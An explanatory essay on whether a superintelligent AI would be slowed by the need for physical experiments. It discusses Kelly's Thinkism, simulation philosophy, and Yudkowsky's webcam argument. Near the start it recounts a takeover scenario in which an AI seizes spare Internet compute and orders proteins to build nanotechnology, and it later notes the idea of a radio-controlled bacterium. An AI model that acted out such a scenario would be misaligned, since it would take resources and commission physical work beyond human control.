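# Does a superintelligent system need physical experiments? Cheap simulation and costly real-world testing

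## What the dispute is about

A superintelligent system is an AI system that reasons much better than the best people in nearly every field. Technologists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about how quickly such a system could make discoveries in medicine, materials or engineering, where people have mostly learned by experiment. A computer may reason thousands of times faster than a person, but cell cultures still grow at their usual rate. Some writers conclude that waiting for physical tests would limit how quickly the system made discoveries, however fast it reasoned, a claim called the experimental bottleneck. Others expect a good enough reasoner to need few tests, to speed up the ones it needs, or to run most of them on a computer.

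Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made an early case for the bottleneck in *Thinkism* (2008), where he attacked a particular scenario. In this scenario, a smarter-than-human AI appears on the Internet and takes over the spare computing power there within hours. In a few more hours it learns to design artificial proteins, the kind of molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins for customers, and two days later a courier delivers the parts. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound, and this device builds more advanced ones. Within days of its appearance, the AI has working nanotechnology, meaning machinery with parts the size of molecules.

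People who expected something like this spoke of the Singularity, a point at which self-improving machines advance technology faster than anyone can foresee. Kelly imagines the AI arriving on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who hopes to live until such a machine can cure ageing. Kelly says "not much" would happen the next day.

### Kelly's argument

Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He found it in the essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", which *Singularity paper*, a reading list on the LessWrong Wiki, places among the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kelly was struck by the essay's remark that even humans could probably solve the difficulties in question, given hundreds of years to think.

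Kelly objects that thinking about possible data does not produce the data. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature, or get from the record of nuclear fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes the same point in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. He asks what would still be scarce if machines outdid people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. Much of his answer is physical, such as beam time, specimens and telescope schedules.

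It is hard to dispute that some facts have to be measured. The laws of physics do not specify which molecules a liver cell contains, so somebody has to look. But people have already examined a great many cells, and their records may hold answers that nobody has worked out. This leaves open how often a problem is unsolved because a measurement is missing.

Kelly writes that experiments on living things also take time, at least days and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He expects a cure for death to need many generations of experiments on organisms before anyone tries it on people.

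Kelly's last step is meant to rule out simulation as a way around slow physical experiments. He grants that people will one day simulate an atom or a cell, and run the simulation much faster than the real thing, but somebody still has to test the model against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* rests on a closely related premise, that an accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. DeBardeleben also ties a simulation's predictions to real-world measurements, though he adds that a well-tested simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach a laboratory. This limits Kelly's argument, which shows that checking a model takes calendar time but not that every later use of the model does. One slow check might justify relying on a very large number of fast answers.

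In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement in The Technium, Kelly adds that the most innovative experiments do not always come from the smartest scientists, and that persistence often wins. This is weaker support because it compares people with other people, and the range of ability among working scientists is narrow compared with the supposed gap between people and a superintelligent system.

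### The opposing answer

The reply to Kelly comes down to two claims, and neither of them is that thought alone is enough.

One argument is that an AI system is itself part of the physical world, since it runs on machines, and can get experimental access to that world. If it can send messages and pay for services, it can commission experiments. Even the scenario that Kelly attacks includes physical work, since laboratories make the proteins and a courier carries them. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a system might order one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering each drug separately. Or it might obtain a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could give instructions without waiting for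 people to carry out each step. The companion raises these as possibilities to look for and offers no design for either.

The other claim is that running a simulation is itself a physical experiment, and a cheap one. A computer is a physical object, and running a program means putting it into a chosen state and observing what follows. A second run uses a little more electricity. An early version of this idea appears in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a 1993 essay in which Vinge observed that natural selection has to use the world as its own simulator, because a design is tested only when animals live or die with it. Humans can ask "what if" using a model of the world in their heads. A reader of Kelly's republished essay made a similar point about digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular physical systems. The reader wrote that when a large part of reality is in the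 model, experimenting on the model is the thinking, but allowed that the model will not cover everything.

Researchers in artificial life, who evolve robots and virtual creatures by repeated selection, have long disagreed about how much simulation can cover. *Simulated Reality*, a text from Brandeis University, says a simulated robot can face something like real physical complexity without being limited to real time. It also calls a complete simulator impossible, because reality has endless detail. Critics in the field argued that creatures in a realistic simulation would evolve more slowly than real time, would fail once somebody built them, or both. The first objection matters because a simulation saves time only if it runs faster than the physical process it replaces.

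### The terms, and a loaf of bread

Suppose a baker wants the best oven temperature for a new loaf.

An **experiment** changes something on purpose and observes what follows. The baker sets the oven to 220°C, bakes a loaf and cuts it open. **Passive data** are observations made without intervening in what is observed, such as notes on the loaves and oven settings of every other bakery in town. The notes are useful, but if the bakeries with the hottest ovens also use the wettest dough, the baker cannot tell from the notes which of the two gives the better crust. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues more generally that passive observation leaves many hypotheses undecided, and that somebody has to set up the conditions needed to tell them apart.

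A **simulation** is a computation whose steps represent the behaviour of another system, called its target. If the baker wrote a program to calculate how heat moves through dough, the target would be the loaf in the oven. The program needs some facts about dough to begin with, and the baker has to bake some bread to find out whether the program is right.

**Latency** is the time from starting an experiment to having its result. If mixing, rising, baking and cooling take four hours, the latency is four hours. **Throughput** is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. With one small oven, the baker finishes two loaves in an eight-hour day. Using eight of these ovens raises the throughput to sixteen loaves a day but doesn't change the latency.

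A **round** is a batch of experiments run together, before the baker uses any result to choose the next batch. Eight loaves at 180, 190 and so on up to 250°C make one round. If the loaf at 220°C comes out best, the baker can run a second round of eight loaves between 210 and 230°C. **Serial depth** is the number of rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the last. Here it is two. Given enough ovens, the wait is roughly the serial depth multiplied by the latency, or eight hours.

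If seven of the ovens are taken away, leaving one, a careful baker can still find the best temperature about as precisely with seven loaves by using the results of all the earlier loaves to choose each new temperature, provided that quality rises to a single peak and then falls. That is fewer than half as many experiments, but they take 28 hours because the serial depth has risen from two to seven. Running fewer experiments can therefore take longer, so an argument that a clever reasoner needs less data does not show that it finishes sooner.

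In these terms, the weak point of the nanotechnology scenario is its serial depth. It allows two days of latency for the proteins and assumes they work on the first attempt. If the design needed twenty rounds of correction, the AI would wait forty days at two days per round, or five years at three months per round.

### Need, number and duration

Much of this literature conflates three questions: whether a problem requires any new experiments, how many it requires, and how long they take. In a single paragraph, Kelly claims that no amount of reading will reveal how the body works, that finding the right hypothesis takes "tons of experiments", and that the results take days, months or years to arrive. A reader who accepts the first claim may feel committed to the other two, but a problem could require only three new experiments, or thousands that all fit into one afternoon.

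The replies also divide along these lines. If Anyone Builds It lists several ways in which better thinking can stand in for testing. Noticing that old observations already contain the answer removes the need for a test. Running several tests at once on the same material, and untangling the mixed results by analysis, reduces the number of tests. Finding an equally reliable but quicker test saves time. Building a device that works whichever of the ten most likely answers is true makes it unnecessary to find out which one is. Each approach is plausible for some problems, but success with one is little evidence that the others will work.

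Luuk offers a small mathematical model of what happens when intelligence affects only the choice of tests. An agent tries ideas one at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would help, its chance of choosing a helpful one on any given test is

β + (1 − β)r.

When one idea in ten is helpful, a strong agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of choosing a helpful idea, and a weak one with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the strong agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. As helpful ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two β values. Every test takes the same time for both agents. In Luuk's computer runs, a flawless chooser took 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, though the two settings also differed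 somewhat in other ways.

Luuk's model shows how much agents can gain from choosing better ideas to test when nothing else changes. The limit on that gain depends on assuming that each test takes a fixed time and that agents test one idea after another, and the other side disputes both assumptions. Luuk exempts purely digital work, where tests run at the speed of the computer.

Hardly anyone defends the extremes. Kelly has no doubt that a very capable AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions no human would, but he rules out instant discovery. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the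 hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. The companion adds that the comparison overstates the limit, since thinking can also replace some of the slow part. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, also grants that models need physical tests.

Some estimates fall between these positions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a century of biological progress in five to ten years, according to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds a century of progress in technology as a whole more likely than not within a decade, even after raising the research effort required tenfold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. If that is right, Kelly's readers would live through a hundred years of change in ten, despite his assurance that they could relax.

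## Access to experiments, and simulation as one kind of them

The situatedness argument, the reply to Kelly that an AI system is already part of the physical world, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system runs on a computer, and a computer is a physical machine with inputs and outputs.
2. Through the inputs, the system can read instruments. Through the outputs, it can direct people, order laboratory work and run machines.
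3. Whoever can change something on purpose and observe what follows can experiment.
4. So an AI system can experiment, and it is wrong to picture pure thought on one side and the world on the other.

An AI system could run physical experiments through a technician, as a professor does by emailing instructions and reading the results the next morning. It could also control the equipment directly. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with first giving an AI system this kind of control over laboratory equipment, in 1990. Adam, a later robot that studied yeast genes, stored competing hypotheses as logical statements and chose experiments that would tell them apart. It carried out the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam made new discoveries this way without anything like a biologist's general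 ability, so a system does not need great intelligence to run physical experiments.

Somebody has to connect a system to laboratory equipment before it can run physical experiments itself. King separates systems like Adam from those that plan research, write code and produce reports entirely on a computer. *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute* (Dsouza, 2026) similarly distinguishes an "AI scientist" that works only with literature and code from one that gets new information from the world. A system that can only exchange text with its operators would have to persuade them to run its experiments, and they could refuse.

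### What access leaves open

Suppose a well-connected system emails a laboratory to order a test of whether a new protein kills a certain bacterium. The laboratory charges for the protein, may refuse to make it on safety grounds, and needs several days to grow the bacteria. The situatedness argument establishes that the system can place the order, but not what the laboratory will charge, whether it will agree, or how long the wait will be.

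Kelly himself accepts that useful AI systems must be "embodied in the world", and he therefore expects the pace of the world to limit how fast they progress. He and his critics can reach opposite conclusions from the same fact because it does not determine how long an experiment takes. Dsouza similarly distinguishes between showing that a machine can calculate something in principle and making a discovery with finite time, finite energy and limited access to clean experimental results.

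Greater intelligence would help with some of these obstacles more than others. A superintelligent system could earn money to pay for experiments, and if one laboratory turned it down, it could make a better case or try another. Waiting may be harder to avoid. A reader of *Think Twice* expected the slowest parts of a civilisation to hold back the rest as it accelerated, and called the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the best current example. Accelerators have nothing like Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

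The situatedness argument therefore refutes the picture of an AI that has ideas but no way to test them. Some tests would slow an AI down more than others.

### Is a simulation an experiment?

A system with its own computers can run a simulation without a laboratory's permission, and often with little delay. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Science With Thought Experiments*, Battista (2013) imagined an extreme case, in which an advanced AI perfectly simulates part of the world and runs a million thought experiments there without touching or observing the real thing. If running a simulation counts as an experiment, as some of Kelly's critics hold, this AI would meet Kelly's demand for experiments entirely on a computer.

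Scientists have described simulations as experiments since at least 1949, when Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam wrote of "experiments" performed theoretically, with no physical apparatus. In 2001 Norton and Suppe called simulation "just another form of experimentation". The philosopher Beisbart (2017) quotes both remarks in *Are computer simulations experiments?* and argues that Norton and Suppe are wrong.

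His opening example is a cosmologist who simulates how galaxies formed from matter spread almost evenly through the early universe. The result does not match what she knows of the real universe, so she changes the starting distribution of matter and runs the program again. Like an experimenter, she adjusts the setup, watches what happens and may be surprised.

According to Beisbart, experimenting on something requires intervening on it and observing that same thing to learn how it reacts. If a cosmologist running a simulation is experimenting, she must be experimenting on something, and the only plausible candidates are the computer and the universe.

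Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a simulation study is an experiment on the computer itself. She calls such studies "material experiments in a straightforward sense", because the researcher acts on a programmed machine and observes what it does. One of her reasons is that researchers have to worry about hardware faults, which can spoil a result.

Beisbart replies that the researcher does not usually observe the machine. If the program prints "1.2", she may read it as the surface temperature of a simulated star, and she typically does not know what the processor did to produce it. She may not even know which computer ran the program, since some networks assign jobs to machines at random. Hardware faults can also spoil a saved file, and opening a file is not an experiment. Beisbart prefers to think of the computer as an instrument.

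His objection is weaker for a superintelligent system. He concedes that it does not apply to researchers who know their hardware well enough, and such a system might know exactly what its chips were doing. Its simulations could then count as experiments on its chips, but it would learn about stars from them only if the calculation matched how stars behave.

Beisbart makes a similar point by imagining a mathematician who can do any calculation in her head within milliseconds, with the same kinds of error as a computer. Researchers could use her answers exactly as they use a simulation's output, yet nobody would say that she had run an experiment on her brain. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, likewise hold that a simulation's power to represent and predict does not come from the physical machine. If so, the fact that a simulation is a physical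 process does little to help Kelly's critics, because thinking is also a physical process and Kelly's complaint was that thinking is not enough.

That leaves the universe as the thing the cosmologist experiments on. But she neither changes nor observes it while the simulation runs. Beisbart also raises an objection he calls over-control: the assumptions researchers need to set up a simulation imply its result, which is not true of an experiment.

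He illustrates this with the experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that many physicists around 1890 thought carried light. They needed many assumptions to build the apparatus and interpret its readings, but none of these assumptions determined the result. A programmer simulating the experiment would have to assume, openly or not, either that the Earth moves through the ether or that it does not, and that assumption would determine the output.

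One objection is that researchers also experiment on systems whose laws they know. For example, fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations, but these are often too hard to solve, so people measure a real flow instead. Beisbart replies that they could run the same experiment without knowing the equations, whereas a simulation needs equations to start from. Simulations that include random numbers are no exception, because researchers generally make sure the random variation is too small to affect the results they care about.

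It follows that a simulation cannot refute its own assumptions. If the cosmologist's galaxies come out wrong, she knows it from astronomical data.

Beisbart proposes that simulations can model possible experiments. Changing the starting conditions stands in for an intervention, and reading the output stands in for an observation. A simulation can replace a real experiment when researchers know that it represents both the intervention and the system's reaction accurately enough for their purpose. This supports much of what Kelly's critics argued, but someone still has to establish that the simulation is accurate enough.

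Philosophers also disagree about how much more a real experiment can teach. In *Experiments versus models*, Morgan describes an experiment in economics as a version of the real world inside an artificial laboratory, and a model as an artificial world built to represent the real one. She thinks both can surprise researchers, but only experiments can confound them, by producing something their theory does not allow for. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, extend the discussion of surprise to thought experiments and theoretical derivations. A calculation on paper can astonish the person who did it, so surprise alone is poor evidence that a result came from observing the world.

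Parke (2014) denies that experiments in general surprise researchers more than simulations do, or give better grounds for conclusions about the world. Many physical experiments also use stand-ins, which is one reason to take her view seriously. Researchers who test a drug on mice, for example, still have to argue that people will react as mice do. A good enough simulation of a human liver might predict patients' reactions better than the mice would.

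### Why simulated trials are cheap

Suppose an engineer simulates a footbridge in a storm. If her model is simple enough, she can calculate an hour of storm in a few seconds, and a collapse wastes only that computing time. She can test a thousand designs at once on a thousand computers. After each trial she can return the bridge to exactly its earlier state, change one cable and repeat the same storm, which is impossible with real weather. She can also read the force at every point in the structure, including places where no sensor would fit.

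Running a simulation faster cuts the latency of each trial, and running more copies raises the throughput. Exact resets can reduce the number of trials needed. Any difference between two runs must come from the change the engineer made, so she doesn't have to repeat trials to average out the weather. If the baker with one oven could simulate a loaf in one second, the seven rounds would take seven seconds instead of 28 hours, and serial depth would hardly matter.

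Simulation lets developers test a system harmlessly when a real failure would injure people. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, notes that developers can use simulation to create rare scenarios such as hazardous driving conditions. A self-driving car can crash repeatedly in a simulator before anyone tests it on a road.

Speed is the least dependable of these advantages, because more accurate simulations usually take more computing. In 2013, according to *Think Twice*, researchers needed huge computers to simulate small groups of atoms for a few microseconds. The essay predicts that superintelligent systems will reduce the computing needed by extracting rules of thumb from detailed simulations. A system might use several thousand general rules about how large collections of atoms behave instead of calculating the motion of every atom. Once experiments had confirmed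 parts of its model, it could run those parts at millions of times the speed of the real process.

The engineer can see every number in the model of the bridge, but some of them may be guesses, and the computer displays a guessed stiffness to as many decimal places as a measured one.

### Consequences and missing facts

Battista's AI could have all these advantages and still learn only what followed from its starting knowledge. Arnold (2011) states this limit in his title, *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*. The AI could still learn a great deal within the limit, because people often fail to notice what their knowledge implies.

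A bridge shows this well. Every bridge has natural frequencies at which it sways when something disturbs it, and if footsteps arrive at one of those frequencies the swaying can build up, an effect called resonance. The simplest model treats the bridge as a weight on a spring, with a frequency of

f = (1/2π)√(k/m),

where k is the stiffness and m is the moving mass. For a stiffness of 8 million newtons per metre and a mass of 50,000 kilograms, f is about two cycles per second, close to the rate at which people take steps. The engineer entered only a stiffness and a mass, and she has learned that crowds may shake the bridge. She can also work out that making it 2.25 times as stiff would raise the frequency to three cycles per second, away from the usual walking rate. Nobody has had to build anything. *Think Twice* expects much of biology to become as routine as bridge design, once superintelligent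 systems have found and tested the relevant rules.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, explain how people can learn from what is already in their heads. For example, a wide glass and a thin glass have the same height and hold water up to the same level. When asked which will spill first if both are tipped at the same rate, people often answer wrongly. But if they close their eyes and rotate their hands as though holding the glasses, they often find the right answer, the wide glass. Their brains already held information about how liquids move, but not in a form they could put into words. The simulation made it available for speech and further reasoning, so Aronowitz and Lombrozo say that it produces new information only in a limited sense.

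They also give a case from physics, taken from the philosopher Eran Tal. The Bose–Hubbard model describes how particles called bosons behave in a lattice, a regular grid of positions. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the model, and one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. Another group then simulated what physicists should observe if the model were true, and found that it predicted results like those from Zurich. The Zurich results therefore supported the model, though physicists had taken them as evidence against it until the simulation was run. More laboratory work would not have cleared up this confusion, because physicists had misunderstood what the theory predicted.

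A superintelligent system might need fewer simulations of this kind than people do. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that only learners who cannot make every observation freely and cannot fully see how their own models work need simulation. A physicist with perfect inference would have known what the Bose–Hubbard model predicted for Zurich without running a program. She would have reached the same prediction as the computer, with no extra facts about bosons.

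Simulation can also help a learner get more out of each observation. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe Hallucinated Replay, a training method for AI programs that Talvitie introduced in 2014. Suppose a program in a maze predicts that turning left will lead to a red room, and that walking on from there will lead to food. In fact, the turn leads to a blue room, and walking on leads to an empty one. An ordinary method corrects the predictions the program makes from places it actually visited. Hallucinated Replay also trains it to predict the empty room when it imagines walking on from the red room. The red room may not exist, but if the program wrongly imagines itself there again, its next prediction will be closer to the truth. The program still has to walk into the real empty room to get this correction. Talvitie found that the method worked in some settings where comparable methods struggled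 with the same data.

When a model lacks a fact, running it more often does not supply the fact. Suppose the body breaks down a new drug at an unknown rate r, so that the fraction left after t hours is

e^(−rt).

If chemists know only that r lies between 0.1 and 1 per hour, then between 0.25% and 55% of the drug could remain after six hours. A computer can run the model a million times with different values of r, but nothing in the output shows which value is right. Measuring the drug once, after one hour, could narrow the range a great deal, since 90% would remain at the slowest rate and 37% at the fastest.

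The simulation can still show whether the measurement is worth making. If doctors need the drug to last for only ten minutes, at least 85% of it will remain whichever value is correct, so the doctors may not care about the exact rate. A system that reasoned this way could save physical experiments for facts that would change its decisions.

A model can also contain a mistake that its user has no reason to suspect. Aronowitz and Lombrozo give the example of a golfer who always expects the ball to land farther left than it does. The golfer will repeat the error by imagining more swings, but can expose it by comparing an imagined swing with a real one.

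A system may be able to work out a fact that its model leaves out from other facts the model contains. For example, the rate at which the body breaks down a drug depends on the behaviour of atoms, so a system that knew which molecules the patient's liver contained and had enough computing power might calculate the rate from the laws of physics instead of measuring it. Battista's AI starts with the knowledge already on the Internet, and it could do without new observations only if that knowledge contained or implied the facts it needed.

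### Mistaking a discovery for a fault

A system that had learned only from simulations might also misread the real world. Liang bases this worry on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued that major advances begin with anomalies, results that the accepted theory cannot explain. Scientists who trust their apparatus tend to believe an anomaly and question the theory. Liang expects an AI trained entirely in simulation to blame anomalies on the simulation and keep the theory. He concludes that its knowledge could not grow beyond current human science.

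Inside a simulation, the AI would be right to attribute an odd result to the program, its inputs or the hardware, because nothing else is involved. This becomes dangerous if the AI later treats a real measurement that contradicts its model the same way.

People find these cases difficult too. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that researchers usually test many assumptions together, so a failed prediction does not show which one is wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's laws. They kept the laws and assumed there was an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers tried the same remedy and searched for a planet they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory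 of gravity.

Astronomers had recorded Mercury's odd motion for decades before Einstein explained it. A system confined to simulations but supplied with such records could find the same mismatch, so Liang's conclusion is too strong unless the system has no real measurements. Explaining a mismatch can be harder than finding it. Adding a planet to the model could account for the orbit of either Uranus or Mercury, and astronomers needed telescopes to learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

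## What can be learned from data already collected

Einstein explained Mercury's orbit from old records. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a better reasoner would learn far more from existing data than people do, and he illustrated this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change at a rate of one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. After years of work, scientists have two main theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a program that repeatedly updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid begins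 to arrive, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to make major changes to the laws of motion they had guessed. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity within three frames. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curving of space and time by matter. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though the reasoner might favour Isaac Newton's older theory of gravity. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

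### Why three frames might be enough

The ideal reasoner in this argument uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning from data. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. If the shortest program for a hypothesis h is L(h) bits long, its starting probability, or prior, is roughly proportional to

2^(−L(h)).

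Each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability, so a theory whose program is ten bits shorter than its rival's starts out about a thousand times as probable. The reasoner then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and redistributes the probability among the rest.

Physical laws rank highly under this rule because they are short. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders guess that a program stating general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, contains about 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky accepts that each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but millions of halvings would be more than enough to single out one short theory.

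The third frame matters because measuring an acceleration takes three positions. Suppose the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and someone drops the apple at the first. It falls 5.4 millimetres before the second frame and another 16.3 before the third. The difference between those distances, divided by the square of the time between frames, gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

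No real machine could follow the recipe exactly, because it requires infinite computing power. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, far too many for any computer to try one by one, so a superintelligent system would need a cleverer way to find the right theory among them.

### The pull between two apples

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames do not contain the necessary information, however well the viewer reasons. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples should attract each other too. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force is

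F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds it would move 1.3 nanometres, about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and shows one metre, this movement is about a millionth of a pixel.

The post gives an acceleration about ten times too small, apparently because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass. It also says the apples would take five days to meet in empty space, not about 30 hours. Neither error affects the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples.

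Averaging over a huge number of videos would remove the effect of random gusts, but not an error that always points the same way. As titotal points out, two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, and this could push them together slightly every time. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798, he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance, shut away from draughts.

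Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still. Their predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion. The differences are larger in astronomy. Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a tenth of an arcsecond for each trip around the Sun. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The post gives 38 arcseconds per century, which was the first estimate, from 1859.

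### More frames and more theories

Most of the 7.4 million bits in a frame are redundant. A red pixel is usually next to another red pixel, and the next frame shows nearly the same apple. Once a viewer works out that the apple accelerates steadily, it can predict the later frames, so titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20. An expensive camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records an enormous number of bits but almost no information. Similarly, the physicists in Yudkowsky's story learn hardly anything from the fifth grid.

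The steady acceleration also fits many theories. The camera might be on a spaceship whose engines are running. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might have some hidden property like electric charge. If masses attract each other, the force might weaken with distance in many ways. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million over a metre of height, too little for a webcam to detect. Newton's explanation also requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, so titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would count against it.

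Readers who defended Yudkowsky looked for more information in the picture. A lens bends red and blue light by slightly different amounts, and the coloured fringes this leaves around the apple might reveal something about optics. But a webcam records only the total light passing through each of three filters, which is not enough to work out how bright the light was at every wavelength.

Others argued that the apple itself is evidence, because apples need chemistry and sunlight, and a reasoner that worked out which laws allow apples to exist might rule out a purely Newtonian world. titotal had anticipated this argument and used computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. The defenders answered that a program for drawing a convincing apple is longer than the laws of physics, so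 the simplicity rule would favour a real apple.

That answer is incomplete because the laws of physics alone do not produce a picture. A complete hypothesis must also specify where the camera is, what is in front of it, and how it turns light into numbers, which could take far more bits than the laws themselves. The reasoner might even prefer strange laws that made the camera easier to describe. One defender allowed a megabyte for the description and thought a gigabyte of video, showing an apple falling in a forest, might be enough to find the laws. A megabyte is slightly more than one uncompressed frame, including its redundant data, so on these figures it is much more plausible that a gigabyte would be enough than that three frames would.

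### Considering a theory and believing it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give general relativity a fairly high probability. The story promises only that the reasoner would consider it, which asks much less. In fact, a reasoner that starts with every possible program has general relativity on its list before it sees anything.

To believe one theory over another, it needs evidence that fits one better. The rule is

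final odds = prior odds × (how well theory A predicts the data ÷ how well theory B does).

If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than Newton's, its prior odds are about one in 10^30. Both theories predict the webcam's frames equally well, so the odds are the same after a thousand frames. If general relativity had the shorter program, as some defenders suspect, it would be much more probable from the start, and the frames would still not change the odds. Its equations are very compact in the right notation, but the program may also have to define that notation, so its length depends on which mathematics the reasoner takes for granted.

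Simplicity can still be a good guide when experiments can't distinguish between theories. After Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Einstein later offered an alternative, special relativity. His theory explained the same result without an ether, and physicists came to prefer it.

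Having the right theory on a list of candidates is also useful, because a system can calculate where its predictions differ from those of rival theories and check whether anyone has already made the relevant measurement. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did. A real system would have libraries of scientific results to work from, so what it could learn would not depend much on whether the three-frame claim is true.

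### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907 from the old observation that all objects fall at the same rate when air does not slow them. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to better than one part in ten million. Einstein also had special relativity, which he had built on the laws of electricity and magnetism. He imagined a person in a closed lift. If the lift accelerated through empty space, a dropped apple would hit the floor just as it does on Earth, and nothing inside the lift would show whether it was accelerating or at rest on Earth. Einstein treated this as a principle and looked for laws consistent with it.

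Objects would fall the same way inside an accelerating spaceship, which titotal lists as a rival explanation to gravity. Einstein was led to general relativity by noticing that the two can't be told apart. A few frames of different objects falling together might therefore suggest the right idea to a good enough reasoner, even though they could not confirm it.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, stress that Einstein started from principles, not from data about Mercury, and looked for tests afterwards. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, similarly argues that he had too few observations to find the theory by generalising from them. Data about Mercury still helped him. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier version of the theory to calculate the unexplained precession of Mercury's orbit and got 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein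 later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The final theory gave 43, which matched the observations. Existing data had helped to reject a wrong theory and had supported the right one, without any new observations.

The next test did have to wait for a total eclipse. General relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers could photograph stars that close to the Sun only during an eclipse. British expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe photographed them in May 1919, and the results supported Einstein. Earlier attempts had failed because of rain in 1912 and the outbreak of war in 1914. Einstein was then predicting only about half the correct bending, so a clear view in 1914 would have counted against him.

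Physicists lost little by waiting four years for an eclipse to test general relativity. Within weeks of Einstein publishing his equations, Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that describes black holes, and Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. Both worked on paper from a theory that might have been wrong, and no machine depended on it until engineers put atomic clocks in navigation satellites in the 1970s. A drug company could not go ahead with an untested drug in the same way, because a wrong guess might kill patients.

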